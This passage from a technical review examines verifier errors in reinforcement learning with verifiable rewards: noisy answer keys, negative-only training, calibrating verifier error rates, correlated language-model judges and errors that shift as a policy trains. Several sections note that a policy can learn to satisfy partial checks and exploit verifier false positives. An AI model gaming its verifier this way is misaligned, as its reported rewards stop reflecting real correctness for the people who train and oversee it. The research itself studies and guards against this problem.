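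Accuracy also fell when the labels were hard to match. With random integers as keys, such as any number from 1 to 1,000, it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Zhu and Kang don't explain this drop. Rare lucky matches may have steered the training, since GRPO gives a lone accepted response a large advantage.

Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms with half the answer keys wrong, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction, which they supplied with the true share of wrong keys. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys.

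They attribute the failure to errors that depend on the question. That is probably part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The forward correction leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and without a KL penalty there is no shift in the optimum for it to undo, so it should have helped little with random flips either. Testing it on random flips at the same rate, in the same setup, would have distinguished the two explanations.

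Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples. Repairing the labels was the only remedy that worked. With the forward correction, its rate now set to 0.62, the models still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below the clean runs, and one of them did markedly worse than with plain GRPO.

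### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make nearly all their errors in one direction. For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose training on rejected responses and never directly rewarding accepted ones. Their method, NOPO, does not require knowing the verifier's error rates. They argue that measuring these rates requires labelled answers, which may not exist, and that the false-positive rate rises as the policy learns to satisfy the partial checks.

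They measured how much such verifiers' false-positive and false-negative rates differ on responses from Qwen3-4B before training. Each false-positive rate in the table is one minus the share of wrong responses that the verifier caught.

| Benchmark and verifier | ρ+ | Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Share of rejected responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 100% |
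| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | 100% |
| TACO, public tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | 100% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 65.2% | 73.0% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking itself | 87.5% | 46.3% | 95.8% |

The tests and constraint checks score 100% in the last column by design, because they check only for properties that every correct answer must have. On OlympiadBench, the figures imply a J of only about 0.12, yet 96% of rejections are correct.

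NOPO lowers the probability of each rejected response but limits this penalty in two ways. The penalty shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under a reference policy, so training doesn't keep suppressing a response that is already very unlikely. It is also proportional to the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 responses, each of the 12 rejected ones gets a weight of 0.25, and if it accepts none, the group has no effect. Xu and colleagues include this second limit because rejections alone don't indicate where the lost probability should go.

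At the start of training, these weights are the same as Dr. GRPO's. In that group of 16, Dr. GRPO also gives each rejected response an advantage of −0.25, and NOPO leaves out the +0.75 for the accepted ones. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the first update on a prompt. Pushing rejected responses down makes everything the verifier accepts more likely, including its false positives. The methods differ in how much each prompt counts, in the fading push, and in the random part of the update. GRPO reinforces the accepted responses it samples, while NOPO spreads the gain over all the responses it hasn't pushed down.

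That may explain the results, which depend heavily on the number of attempts. The table shows pass@k for Qwen3-4B, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Benchmark | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Untrained | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| | GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| | NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 |
| LiveCodeBench | Untrained | 26.03 | 34.44 | 42.29 |
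| | GRPO | 29.40 | 36.17 | 41.71 |
| | NOPO | 25.33 | 39.61 | 50.86 |

With 16 or more attempts, NOPO is clearly ahead of GRPO, and it solves problems that the untrained model misses in 512 attempts. With one attempt, GRPO is ahead by 10 points on CodeContests, and NOPO is slightly worse than the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. GRPO is still the better choice here for someone who needs one good answer, even though it rewards false positives.

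Across the five benchmarks, NOPO's average pass@16 was 52.9% for Qwen3-4B and 52.1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO. NOPO scored below GRPO only once, when Qwen3-8B checked its own answers on OlympiadBench. That verifier rejected only 9% of wrong responses, so NOPO had few rejections to learn from. After NOPO training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B also averaged 29.5% pass@16 on three other sets of programming problems, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% before training.

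Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO and two other methods, neither of which uses error rates. They did not test it against the backward or forward correction, so it is unknown whether a calibrated correction would do better on the same one-sided verifiers.

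## How well can the error rates be measured with labelled answers?

A few hundred labelled responses can be enough to measure a verifier's error rates accurately on responses like those in the sample. It is much harder to make the sample resemble what the policy writes during training.

The direct method is to run the verifier on a labelled calibration set. The fraction of wrong responses it accepts estimates ρ+, and the fraction of correct responses it rejects estimates ρ−.

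### How many labels does it take?

El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value. With m responses, the chance that an estimated rate is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). There are two rates to estimate, so the chance that their sum is off by 2t or more is at most 4·exp(−2mt²), where m is now the size of the smaller group. Setting 2t equal to δJ gives the number of correct responses, and of wrong ones, that will estimate J to within a fraction δ of its value with probability at least 1 − η:

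m ≥ 2·ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

They hold out a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, which they calculate gives 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. At 95% confidence, the error in J is at most √(2·ln(80)/747), or about 0.108. That is 23.5% of the estimated J for one of their two mathematics reward models and 18.4% for the other.

The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for any pair of rates. The usual normal approximation, using the measured rates, gives errors of about 0.045 and 0.036.

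However, the reported error rates don't fit a sample of 747. The appendix gives 0.2157 and 0.3235 for the Llama reward model, and no whole number of errors out of 747 rounds to either figure. All four rates for the two models do match whole numbers out of 102 (22, 33, 2 and 40). If the sample was actually 102, the bound on the error in J grows to 0.29, and the normal approximation gives 0.12 for the Llama model and 0.10 for the other.

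The number of labels needed scales with 1/J², so noisy verifiers need far more. Estimating J to within 20% takes about 450 responses of each kind at J = 0.7 and about 22,000 at J = 0.1. The backward correction is also most sensitive to a wrong estimate when J is small.

If a verifier accepts none of n wrong responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. This is called the rule of three. Accepting none of 100 wrong responses is therefore compatible with ρ+ = 0.03. If a verifier had that rate and ρ− = 0.1, more than half of the responses it accepted would be wrong on prompts that the policy solves 2% of the time.

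These formulas also assume that the labelled responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt usually aren't. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses to each of 24,998 prompts and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on the same prompt. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such responses carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. The correlation may come partly from prompt difficulty and partly from shared answer formats. Whatever the cause, it is better to label one response to each of many prompts than many responses to a few.

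### Published rates

Some of the best-known figures are not error rates in the sense needed here. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the over 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. They collected 226,000 responses rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, though their abstract presents it as a share of all responses. It depends heavily on how often the model is right.

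The false-negative rate, ρ−, is the same 87,000 mistakes divided by the number of correct responses. There were about a million responses. If nearly all the others passed and were correct, ρ− was roughly 87,000 out of 860,000, or 10%.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy, which doesn't show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives. At least two people labelled each response collected from 22 models, and the benchmark keeps one correct and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions. Because the two kinds are equally common, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o, given the reference answer, was 93.15% accurate, so its J was 0.86. Qwen3-32B had a J of 0.92 with the reference answer and 0.58 without it.

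The conversion doesn't work for Math-Verify, a popular rule-based library, which scored 45.9% overall and 8.6% on answers in words. A verifier that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. The benchmark probably counts it as a verifier error when the library can't parse an answer, even if the answer is wrong, whereas in training an unparsed answer would usually get a reward of 0.

The benchmark's harder version contains 1,000 responses on which strong judges disagreed, and 709 of them are wrong. A judge that rejected every response would therefore be 70.9% accurate, barely below GPT-4o's 72.6%.

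The table below also draws on two studies discussed later. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested mathematics checkers on rewritten reference answers, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges. Cai and colleagues measured the MATH-500 rates, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, who also give the figure for unit tests.

| Verifier | Responses | ρ+ | ρ− | Source |
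|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Answers to MATH-500 | 0 | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Prime Verifier | Answers to Big-Math | – | about 10% | Calculated from Xu and colleagues |
| Four checker configurations | Rewritten reference answers | – | 4.8–46.2% | Xin |
| Original MBPP tests | Programs from an untrained model | 15.3% | – | Gupta and Joshi |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K answers, half altered | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
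| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K answers, half altered | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS programs, half given bugs | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Language-model verifier | Answers to MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no reference answer | Mathematics by Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no reference answer | Mathematics by Qwen3-32B | 83% | – | Zhou and colleagues |

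The rows aren't a ranking, because almost every one uses a different set of responses.

### One library, two settings

Xin's audit rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a space or a final period. Any rejection by the verifier is then a false negative, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

A string-matching checker from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. A cascade that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX, the usual notation for typeset mathematics, and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers, so an estimate of ρ− made under one setting may be far off for training under another.

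These percentages also depend on the mix of rewrites Xin chose. About half of the rewrites for Math-Verify's LaTeX setting changed only whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those, but Xin's counts imply that it rejected only about 3% of the rest. For a policy that never leaves a stray period or line break in its answers, ρ− could be closer to 3% than to 20%. Xin also scores each checker only on the answer forms it claims to handle, so the four percentages come from partly different inputs.

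The cascade failed differently from the others. It never rejected a rewrite, but it reached no verdict on 12.7% of them, mostly because it couldn't parse the answer. In training, failing to reach a verdict on a correct answer usually has the same effect as rejecting it, but needs a different fix.

The audit also found a type of false positive that a modest calibration set could easily miss. The cascade ignores relative differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers overall, but that rate applies to neither group. Even a large calibration set would show none of these errors if all its reference answers were below 10,000, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit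 on the error rate that holds only for such answers.

### Whose mistakes are in the calibration set?

El Mansouri and colleagues used wrong answers that were edited versions of correct ones. Editing takes little effort and leaves no doubt about the labels, but an edited number often contradicts the lines around it. When a model makes its own mistake, it can misread the problem early and reason consistently from there to a wrong final answer, which is harder to catch.

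Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models each solve problems and judge the solutions of all fifteen, without reference answers. To compare solvers fairly, they counted false positives only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. J equals the share of wrong responses rejected minus ρ−, so it could be at most 0.68 for the weaker model's solutions and 0.17 for the stronger model's. The weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Edited solutions probably contain similar errors, in which case ρ+ measured on the calibration set would be too low.

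As a policy improves during training, its mistakes may likewise become harder to catch. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared different models and its judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi treat such drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key.

The evidence from training runs is mixed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of rewards that went to false positives stayed flat over 400 updates for two small models and fell for a third. In the *TinyV* experiments, Xu and colleagues found false negatives in about 20% of responses during training. The share of problems with at least one false negative rose to about half by the end, and they suggest that the policy was exploring new answer formats. But that count is cumulative, so it could only rise. One criterion for choosing training problems was also that only one of a reasoning model's four responses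 had passed, which favors problems the checker misjudges.

Difficulty mainly affects the false-negative rate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judges recognised correct solutions less often on harder problems, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct solutions. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives involved such a mistake.

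A single global ρ− can therefore change even if the verifier treats every type of problem as before. The judge described earlier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a policy trains on equal numbers of problems from those two quarters and solves 10% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones, the pooled ρ− is 5%, which is not the right rate for either quarter. If the policy improves to 60% and 95%, the pooled rate rises to 19%, because more of its correct responses now come from hard problems. A correction that still used 5% would then be wrong on average.

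### What would a sound measurement need?

The calibration responses should come from the current policy, and the measurement should be repeated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring at the start and end of training, each time on responses that the policy itself wrote, and reporting either both rates or J with its margin of error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason for labelling these responses: observations from a training run are in general not enough to detect incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. Their own correction relies on auditing whether the current policy's responses are correct.

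The responses also need sorting by difficulty and answer form, with a separate error rate for each group. Even a small audit can help. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared the original MBPP tests with a much larger set, using 16 programs per task from the untrained model. The tasks where the original tests seemed to accept wrong programs were largely the ones where false positives later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those false positives.

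Labels have to be much more accurate than the verifier, especially when either correct or wrong responses are rare. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 responses right, and the labeller marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong. The responses labelled wrong then include 100 wrong ones and 18 correct ones. A verifier with ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0.2 accepts about 2 of the 100 and 14 of the 18, so its false-positive rate appears to be 14% instead of 2%. Something like this happened with the MBPP tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test set had rejected, and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The 15.3% in the table uses the larger set as its standard, so it may be too high by a similar factor.

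Meeting all these conditions takes many labels. By the normal approximation, estimating J to within 0.05 for a verifier with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 takes about 385 correct and 385 wrong responses. Repeating this for five difficulty levels at four points during training would take about 15,400 labels, even if correct and wrong responses were equally easy to find. When the success probability is 0.02, finding 385 correct responses means labelling about 19,000.

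The online method of Cai and colleagues is a compromise that takes fewer resources. A small language model rechecks a sample of the responses that the rule-based checker rejected, and the results are used to update ρ− as the policy changes during training. This works if the small model's judgements are accurate. But rechecking rejections can't reveal a rise in false positives, because those are all among the accepted responses.

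## Can the error rates be found without labelled answers?

Verdicts alone don't determine a verifier's error rates. Methods that don't use labelled answers must make an assumption instead, usually that certain outcomes are known in advance or that different verifiers make independent mistakes. Real verifiers often violate these assumptions.

### One acceptance rate, three unknowns

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, which means no two values predict the same data. A verifier's acceptance rate is ρ+ + J·p, so it depends on three unknowns: the two error rates and the policy's success probability. If a verifier accepts 45% of responses, each row of this table fits that rate equally well.

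| ρ+ | ρ− | p | J | Share of accepted responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.7 | 52% |

Collecting more responses only makes the estimate of the 45% acceptance rate more precise. Tracking the rate through training doesn't help either, because each new measurement adds another unknown, the policy's new success probability. If the rate rises to 59%, the policy succeeds 70%, 66% or 41% of the time, depending on the row.

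Acceptance rates still put upper limits on the error rates. If J is positive and the same error rates apply to every prompt, the acceptance rate on any group of prompts lies between ρ+, where the policy always fails, and 1 − ρ−, where it always succeeds. If acceptance rates range from 0.12 to 0.78 across groups, for example, then ρ+ is at most 0.12, ρ− is at most 0.22, and J is at least 0.66.

### Prompts with a known outcome

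These limits become exact if the policy always fails on one group of prompts and always succeeds on another. The acceptance rate is then ρ+ on the first group and 1 − ρ− on the second. Classification researchers call such cases anchor points. Scott and colleagues (2013), Menon and colleagues (2015), and Liu and Tao (2016) used versions of this condition to recover the flip rates of noisy labels.

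Individual responses don't need labels, but someone has to know that the success probability is 0 or 1. A small mistake about this probability can distort the estimated error rate when the true rate is also small. If a verifier has ρ+ = 0.01 and ρ− = 0.1, and the policy solves 2% of the supposedly impossible prompts, the verifier accepts 2.8% of the responses, nearly three times the true ρ+.

If we use low acceptance rates to guess which prompts the policy always fails, our estimate of the false-positive rate ρ+ can be too low. A verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 rejects all eight responses on 43% of the prompts that the policy always fails, so the lowest observed acceptance rate would suggest that ρ+ is 0.

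Anchor prompts are also extreme by design, so the verifier's error rates on them may be unusual. Prompts that the policy is sure to solve would show only how often the verifier rejects correct answers to easy problems, and the judge mentioned earlier rejected far fewer correct responses on easy problems than on hard ones. Prompts that the policy is sure to fail have a similar weakness, since its answers may be confused or unfinished and therefore easy to reject. The verifier may accept far more wrong answers on problems that the policy can almost solve.

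Anchors can also come from the answer key. In Xin's audit, each rewritten reference answer is right or wrong by construction. The resulting error rates apply to the rewrites, not to a policy's own answers.

A verifier that errs in only one direction can be used to estimate one of another verifier's error rates. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker studied by Cai and colleagues had no false positives, so every response it accepted was correct. The share of those responses that a language-model judge rejects is an estimate of the judge's false-negative rate, ρ−. This estimate covers only answers written in a form the rule-based checker can read, and the judge's false-positive rate, ρ+, remains unknown.

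### Comparing several verifiers

Comparing the verdicts of different verifiers provides more equations. Two verifiers can return four combinations of verdicts on a response. The probabilities of these combinations sum to 1, so only three are independent, which gives three equations. The unknowns are two error rates for each verifier and one success probability for each set of prompts.

| Verifiers | Sets of prompts | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
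|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter (1980) worked out the case of two verifiers and two sets, where the verifiers were diagnostic tests and the sets were two populations. Dawid and Skene (1979) covered several verifiers and one set, using clinicians who assessed the same patients. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each case is positive, computes each clinician's error rates from those probabilities, updates the probabilities using the error rates, and repeats.

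Both approaches assume that the verifiers err independently once correctness is fixed. Correctness is then the only thing that connects their verdicts, and the covariance between verifiers 1 and 2 is

c₁₂ = J₁·J₂·p(1 − p)

With three verifiers there are three such covariances, and combining them isolates one verifier:

c₁₂·c₁₃ / c₂₃ = J₁²·p(1 − p)

If the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.14, c₁₃ = 0.0875 and c₂₃ = 0.10, the formula gives 0.1225. A similar average over all three verdicts determines p. If p is 0.5, then J₁² = 0.1225/0.25 = 0.49, so J₁ is either 0.7 or −0.7. If verifier 1 accepts 45% of responses, J₁ = 0.7 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, while J₁ = −0.7 gives 0.8 and 0.9.

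The two solutions describe the same data with the labels "correct" and "wrong" swapped. The swap replaces p by 1 − p, ρ+ by 1 − ρ−, and ρ− by 1 − ρ+. This reverses the sign of every J but leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged, so the two solutions can't be distinguished however many verdicts are collected. Assuming J > 0 for one verifier determines the sign of J for all of them, because the covariances show which verifiers have J of the same sign.

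The Hui-Walter method also needs the error rates to be the same on both sets of prompts while the success probability differs. Prompts with different success probabilities usually differ in difficulty, and difficulty changes the error rates. The next table shows what can happen with two equally good verifiers that err independently on each set.

| | True value, easy set | True value, hard set | Estimate |
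|---|---|---|---|
| ρ+ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ρ− | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Success probability | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 easy, 0.09 hard |

The estimates fit the data perfectly, but they miss nearly all the false negatives on the hard set, and the estimated false-positive rate is almost twice the true rate.

Running two policies, such as an early and a late version of the model, on the same prompts removes the difference in prompts but not the difference in responses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories (records of what an agent did) it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. Its proposed protocol corrects for errors only where labelled calibration data cover the new agent, and otherwise reports a set of possible values.

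### Shared blind spots

The most important assumption is that the verifiers' errors are independent, because verifiers that make the same mistakes look accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 programs for the largest-number task. Half are correct, and 100 of the wrong ones start the running maximum at zero. Two test suites leave out lists of negative numbers, so they miss this bug, but they catch every other one. The suites accept the same 600 programs and reject the same 400.

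In fact, 50% of the programs are correct and both suites have ρ+ = 0.2. But anyone who assumes that errors are independent and J is positive would have to conclude from the suites' perfect agreement that neither ever errs and that 60% of the programs are correct.

Adding a perfect third suite makes the problem worse. It rejects the 100 faulty programs that the other two accept. The three-verifier equations then have exactly one solution with J above 0, and in that solution the first two suites make no errors while the perfect suite wrongly rejects one in six correct programs.

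*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that verdicts alone can't determine the success probability or the verifiers' error rates when errors may depend on each other in any way. If the joint distribution of all the verdicts is the same for correct and wrong responses, any success probability from 0 to 1 produces the observed data, so the verdicts can't rule out that every verifier has J = 0. Requiring verifiers to accept correct responses at least as often as wrong ones doesn't help, because equal acceptance rates satisfy that requirement. A method whose 95% intervals for the success probability are valid under these conditions must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

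Even upper limits on the error rates, if outside evidence supplies them, narrow the range of possible success probabilities. If the false-positive rate ρ+ is at most 0.1 and the false-negative rate ρ− is at most 0.2, an acceptance rate of 45% puts the success probability between 0.39 and 0.56. Chen and colleagues also advise recording which verifier accepted each item instead of just counting votes. When they labelled toxic text with three language models, using each model's own calibration roughly halved the width of the resulting range.

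### How correlated are real verifiers?

Language-model judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 language-inference questions, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the same survey-sampling formula as before, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

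All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a defensible reading. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed, they were worth 1.99. The pattern also held when questions were grouped by which of the three answers was correct, which matters for Dawid and Skene's method because it assumes independence within each class.

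Kohli tried that method on the panel. It labelled 70.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Kohli takes this as a sign that the method can misestimate error rates when judges are highly correlated. The method did slightly better than majority voting on one of the other three datasets.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Errors correlated only slightly more within a family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed don't simply explain the shared errors.

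These panels contain only language models. A string comparison and a language-model judge fail for more varied reasons, so their errors may be closer to independent. Their errors could still be correlated if both fail more often on harder prompts. Suppose two verifiers each reject no correct responses on the easier half of the prompts and 40% on the harder half, and err independently on every prompt. Each has ρ− = 0.2 overall, so if their errors were also independent across the whole set, both would reject the same correct response 4% of the time. The actual rate is 8%.

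Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between one verifier's errors on eight responses to the same prompt. Difficulty may also explain part of this correlation. Because the figure is for a single verifier, it doesn't show that different verifiers share errors.

The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs and between 0.38 and 0.69 for numbers, fractions, square roots and other symbolic answers. This suggests that answer form matters, though harder problems may also have more complicated answers. Xin computed the correlation from verdicts and answer keys, without the human labels collected for another part of the study. Some of the policy's mistakes may therefore count as verifier errors, which would make difficulty look like verifier noise.

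### Asking the same verifier again

If a verifier's errors were independent each time it checked the same answer, one verifier could supply all the verdicts needed to estimate its error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate error rates this way in control tasks and Atari games. Their agent collects the rewards it has observed for each combination of state and action, takes the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ from it. The true reward for a given state and action must never vary, because the method counts any variation as noise.

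On five Atari games with 10% noise, correcting with the estimated error rates raised average scores by 84.6% over uncorrected training, compared with 70.4% for the true rates. With 30% noise, the true rates did better, raising scores by 119.8% compared with 80.8% for the estimated rates.

The estimate is biased because it measures errors against the majority vote, which can itself be wrong. With three independent verdicts per response, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and half the responses correct, the estimate of ρ− would be about 0.15 instead of 0.20. More verdicts reduce this bias only if both error rates are below one half, which is a stronger condition than J > 0.

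The method can't measure the error rates of a deterministic checker. Such a checker always gives the same verdict on the same response, so the majority always matches the individual verdicts, and both estimated error rates are 0 however many correct answers the checker rejects.

A language-model judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same response, but those verdicts are too correlated to count as independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments on the two VerifyBench sets described earlier. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged each response ten times under three prompts. In theory, three independent verdicts per response are enough to identify both error rates if J is positive. But on the balanced set, the correlation between repeated verdicts on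 the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Treating the ten verdicts as independent made the judges look much more accurate than they were. Across the 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the resulting 95% intervals for ρ+ never contained the value computed from human labels. The estimated sum of the two error rates was always too low, by a median of 0.31, so the estimate of J was too high by the same amount. This method cannot detect an error when a judge accepts the same wrong response all ten times.

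Zhang and Martinez therefore add a parameter for the correlation. Identifying this parameter along with the error rates generally takes at least five verdicts per response and is impossible if the verdicts never vary. On the balanced set, 90% of the new intervals for ρ+ contained the true value, but their average width was 0.53. An interval that wide, such as 0.1 to 0.63, is little use for correcting a reward.

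The assumption that J is positive also failed in practice: J was zero or negative in seven of the 42 combinations. In all seven, the judge graded the harder set without a reference answer. The method then chose the wrong one of the two possible label assignments and tended to rank wrong responses above correct ones.

A few labels can help, but they don't always settle the sign. When J was near 0.16, labelling 5% of the responses (five to seven) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 0.286 to 0.030. This somewhat overstates the benefit of labelling, because the researchers chose the labelled responses to match the true mix of correct and wrong ones. Six of the 15 estimates still ranked responses in reverse order.

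### Rechecking rejections

In the rechecking method of Cai and colleagues, described earlier, the second verifier can be slower and more careful than the rule-based checker because it judges only a sample of that checker's rejections. But its own mistakes also affect the estimate.

If the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer, a natural estimate of ρ− is

overturned rejections / (acceptances + overturned rejections)

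with the overturned rejections scaled up from the sample. The table applies this to a checker whose true ρ− is 10%. The second verifier misses 16.2% of the correct answers it sees. In the last row it also accepts wrong answers at 33.6%. These are the rates that Gupta and Joshi give for a language-model verifier on MATH-500, which may not be the model used for rechecking.

| Second verifier's ρ+ | Estimated ρ− when p = 0.4 | Estimated ρ− when p = 0.1 |
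|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 11% | 23% |
| 33.6% | 40% | 78% |

Most of the rejected responses are wrong, so even a low false-positive rate means that many correct rejections are reversed. The problem is worst on hard prompts. These mistaken reversals also make the estimate fall as the policy improves, even if the checker's true error rate stays the same.

Correcting the estimate would require the second verifier's error rates, which are just as hard to find without labelled answers. If both verifiers rejected some of the same correct answers, the estimate would be biased downward, because those answers would never count as false negatives. The forward correction would still point in the right direction on average, but using a false-negative rate of 40% instead of 10% would make the backward correction's updates in Dr. GRPO about 1.5 times too large.

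### Learning without the rates

Some training objectives don't need the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) develops one for classification. For each training example, the objective takes the loss between the classifier's prediction and that example's noisy label, then subtracts the loss between the classifier's prediction for a second example and the label of a third. A classifier that always predicts the more common label gains nothing, because it matches unrelated labels just as often.

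For a loss that counts mistakes, minimizing this difference is the same as maximizing the covariance between predictions and noisy labels. This is again the covariance between two verifiers, here the classifier and the source of the labels. In an example from Liu and Guo, 60% of cases are positive, the labels have error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and the classifier has error rates of 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.036, compared with 0.12 for clean labels. Label noise multiplies every classifier's covariance by the labels' J, here 0.3, so the ranking of classifiers doesn't change. Liu and Guo prove that minimizing peer loss leads to an optimal or near-optimal classifier under mild conditions.

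Dr. GRPO works in a similar way. It subtracts the group mean, which compares the verdict on one response with the verdicts on others, so it doesn't need the error rates to find the right average direction.

Peer loss assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on correctness. If the noisy labels contain a systematic mistake, peer loss favors a classifier that reproduces it over one that gets those cases right, because the first classifier's predictions have a higher covariance with the labels.

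## What does theory say when errors depend on the policy's outputs?

When a verifier's errors depend on the response, training can change its error rates, so a positive J guarantees much less than it does when those rates are fixed. A policy can end up always wrong even if J was near 0.9 when training began.

Rad and colleagues analyzed random errors. Gupta and Joshi see the lack of a similar analysis for errors that a policy can exploit as the largest gap in the field. Published theorems cover parts of the problem. The gradient formula, the optimality condition and the three-type example below are direct calculations, not published results.

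### Error rates as averages

Let a(x, y) again be the probability that the verifier accepts response y to prompt x. On a single prompt, ρ+ is the average of a(x, y) over the policy's wrong responses, and 1 − ρ− is its average over the correct ones. The expected observed reward is

R~ = p·(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)·ρ+

Since p, ρ+ and ρ− all depend on the policy's parameters, the product rule gives

∇R~ = J·∇p + (1 − p)·∇ρ+ − p·∇ρ−

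When errors are random, the last two terms are zero and only J·∇p remains, so fixed error rates with J above 0 don't change the best policy.

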